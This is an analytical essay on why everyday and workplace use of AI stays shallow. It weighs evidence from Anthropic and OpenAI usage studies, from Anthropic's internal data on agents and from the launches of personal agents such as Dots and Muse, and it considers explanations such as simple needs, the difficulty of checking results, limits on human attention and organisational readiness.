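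In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life." During a few weeks off to get married, Lambert, an AI researcher, used AI only for searches and creative work, including a seating chart. Family, food, transport and entertainment had hardly changed. Earlier industrial revolutions gave ordinary people cheaper clothes, sewing machines and indoor plumbing, whereas AI's largest benefits may reach them indirectly, for example when a family doctor prescribes a drug that AI helped discover. Lambert expects AI to take decades to spread, though he thinks that for knowledge work it already is, or soon will be, as fundamental as electricity.

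Mollick and Lambert are partly describing different people. Mollick makes films, games and books, and has plenty of projects that would take a team weeks. Lambert knows as much about AI as almost anyone, but for his own wedding he had only a seating chart to give it. His example counts against the idea that everyone would use AI deeply if they understood it. Mollick's case is stronger at work, where people have more tasks they would gladly delegate.

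### Simple needs, or not knowing what is possible

A better product or more training will change little if people's needs are simple, but a demonstration might change a lot if they don't know what AI can do. Usage records look the same in both cases because they leave out requests that people never thought to make.

OpenAI reports that among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, 12% had never used search and 14% had never used reasoning. Nearly all office workers presumably need to look things up sometimes, so habit or unfamiliarity probably explains most of that 12%. But 88% had used search, so most of these users weren't held back by never having tried the basic tools.

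Not knowing what AI can do is a less convincing explanation for the gap among programmers, because they follow AI closely and coding is what models do best. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* reports that Anthropic estimates language models could in theory speed up 94% of computer and mathematical tasks, but finds actual use on only 33%. Anthropic can observe only Claude, so overall AI use must be higher. The theoretical figure also includes tasks where the saving may be too small to bother with. Even so, if a large gap remains among the people who know most about AI, ignorance is unlikely to be the main cause everywhere.

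### What six months of experience adds

If people learn what to ask for and how to ask, experienced users should do better than beginners. In March 2026, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded.

| Comparison | Experienced users' advantage in success rate |
|---|---|
| All conversations | About 5 percentage points |
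| Same narrowly defined task | About 3 points |
| Same task, with controls for model, type of use and country | About 4 points |

(Anthropic's summary describes experienced users' success rate as 10% higher, which is a relative difference and not ten percentage points.)

Anthropic suggests that people may learn by doing, but cautions that the comparison can't prove it. The comparison is between different people rather than the same people as they gain experience, and it leaves out anyone who signed up a year ago and then gave up. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 70% of their conversations and the other half in 50%, for an average of 60%. After six months, 90% of the more successful group are still using Claude, but only 40% of the less successful one. If everyone who remains has the same number of conversations, the average rises to about 64% even though nobody has learned anything.

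The controls may also hide some learning. One of the most useful things a person can learn about AI is which jobs to give it, and a comparison within the same task leaves this out. Experienced users were 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work, and their tasks required more education. A bookkeeper who moves from asking for formulas to handing over whole ledgers has learned something important, even if the success rate on each kind of request stays the same.

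Experienced users in chat were also less likely than newcomers to give Claude an instruction and let it work alone, and more likely to go back and forth with it to improve the work. So deeper use doesn't always mean more delegation, and a company that measures progress by how much its staff delegate could wrongly rate its most careful users as the least advanced.

Taken at face value, a four-point gain is useful but small next to the sevenfold difference in use. Being better at the same requests can't explain why some people use so much more AI than others. The difference more likely comes from the work people have, which parts of it they think to give to AI, and whether they can judge the results.

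### Specifying and checking the work

A model can finish in minutes a report that would take a person days, but someone still has to say what the report is for and notice if it is wrong. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), he adds that the value of a quick research overview depends on whether the user can evaluate it.

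What people get from coding agents depends a lot on what they bring to the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person mostly decided what to do, and Claude mostly decided how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. People in every major occupational group succeeded at coding tasks, so they didn't have to be programmers. Knowing the field the program was for helped, such as knowing what an insurance claim must contain.

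Again, this compares different people, and experts may have larger jobs to hand over. Merali's randomised experiment, in which people made the best models' drafts worse by editing them, is stronger evidence. If people often can't tell a good draft from a bad one, it makes sense for them to ask AI only for things they can check at a glance, and a stronger model won't change that unless they can trust its work without checking.

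### When human attention is the limit

Anthropic's staff are a good test of these explanations because they face few of the usual obstacles. They know what the models can do, their agents work inside the company's chat and calendar, and the company has reorganised its work around AI. Anthropic's study *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened.

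At Anthropic, the hours worked by agents that staff started themselves overtook human working hours in March 2026 and were six times as high by August. Code changes per engineer rose about fivefold from December 2025, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Sales staff closed more deals, and the legal department processed more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools.

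They also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters added much more code, and engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. The researchers point out that engineers didn't adopt agents at random times. Someone about to start a large project has a good reason to start using agents then, but would have written more code anyway.

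Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*. If an agent works for 10 minutes and waits for 40, a model that works twice as fast shortens the session by only five minutes, while one that needs half as many answers from its user could shorten it by 20.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long each employee would need just to read a week's output from their agents, at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results by department.

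| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer's agents therefore produce more than six million words a week. Much of this is presumably code, test results and progress notes that nobody needs to read in full. But the finance department also gets more text than its staff could read even if they did nothing else, and in finance a mistake on one line can matter.

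Staff have responded with what the study calls meta-work, such as building tools to monitor agents or having one agent review another. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. The agents are also bad at judging what deserves attention. One engineer complained that they ask for help with trivial problems as urgently as with real emergencies. A harness that ranked these requests might help that engineer more than a more capable model would.

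Hochstein notes that the study never discusses whether idle agents matter to the business. That's a fair objection to the 80% figure. An agent that waits overnight for an answer costs very little, and a company can have hundreds of idle agents and still get everything it wants. The reading times are better evidence of a limit, because they concern the reading people would need to do to check the work.

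Anthropic isn't a typical company. In an earlier study of its engineers, it acknowledged that they have early access to the newest tools and work in a relatively stable field. Most employees elsewhere have never had more AI output than they could read, so attention can't yet be what's limiting their use of AI. The study is more useful as a guide to what comes next for a firm that solves its other problems.

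### Access to data and changes to the organisation

Many employers have bought AI without deciding what to do with it. While 49% of US employees say their organisation has integrated AI, only 26% say it has communicated a clear plan for doing so. ITPro also reports a finding by the consulting firm Accenture that companies are introducing AI faster than they are changing their processes, and that many AI strategies leave old computer systems unchanged. If an assistant can't reach the order database, even people who understand the assistant well will ask it shallow questions.

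In a Gallup survey, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports the team's use of AI are 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently and 8.7 times as likely to strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done. Gallup calls manager support the strongest driver of adoption, but the survey can't show whether the support or the adoption came first. Managers have more reason to support AI in teams where it already works well. People who tick "strongly agree" on one question also tend to tick it on the next, which would inflate the 8.7 figure more because it compares two such answers.

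Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews about the effects of AI at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. They described few layoffs but less hiring. The finding about reorganising fits the McKinsey figures, since a firm that only gives everyone a chatbot may save people time without turning it into profit. However, the interviews covered only Claude's customers and had no comparison group. Well-run companies may be better both at reorganising and at everything else, so the interviews can't show that reorganising made AI more valuable.

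A controlled trial could separate these effects. A chain with 60 similar branches might give all of them the same model, train the staff in 20, redesign the work in another 20 and make no other change in the rest. If training alone raised the amount of finished, correct work, staff had lacked knowledge. If only the redesigned branches improved, the way work was organised had been the obstacle. The chain would have to measure finished work and errors rather than count prompts, because training will almost certainly increase the number of prompts whether or not it helps.

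For now, the most convincing explanation for shallow use at home is that people's needs there are simple. At work, the evidence suggests that shallow use has more to do with the difficulty of checking results and with organisations that haven't adapted. Unfamiliarity with AI affects a smaller group. These obstacles tend to appear one after another. A firm that connects its data to an AI agent finds that nobody has decided who approves the agent's work, and once it has decided, the approvers don't have time to check it all.

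### Personal agents

Personal agents could change what people delegate at home because they remove two of these obstacles. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, access that an ordinary chatbot lacks. They can also act without a prompt, so the user doesn't have to know what to ask for. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for its more expensive plans and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

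More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. CNA reported his 21 October statement in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. The figure measures breadth of use rather than depth, because it includes both people who ask for a restaurant once and never return and people whose agent does the weekly shopping.

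OpenAI's published data on what people ask ChatGPT ends in September, the month Dots launched, so it is too early to look for an effect of Dots in that data. Before Dots, use of agents varied more between countries than use of most other ChatGPT features. In January, Plus subscribers in leading countries used advanced tools such as Agent, Codex and data analysis two to four times as much as those in a typical country, while use of search, voice and image generation was much more even.

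Anthropic's non-technical staff use personal agents to monitor email and calendars, turn messages into to-do lists and brief them before meetings, which gives an early idea of how other people without technical jobs might use them. These tasks mostly involve reading and summarising, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. But before an agent buys a flight or replies to a landlord, the user has to check the details or accept the risk of a mistake, such as a wrong booking.

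Better evidence would be how many users have an agent complete a purchase or send a message each week, how often they correct or cancel its actions, and how many still use it after three months. If people connect their accounts but still ask mainly for summaries and restaurant suggestions, lack of access was never the main obstacle to deeper use. If they instead hand over errands they now do themselves, the modest requests in today's usage records reflect the limits of the chat window as much as people's needs.
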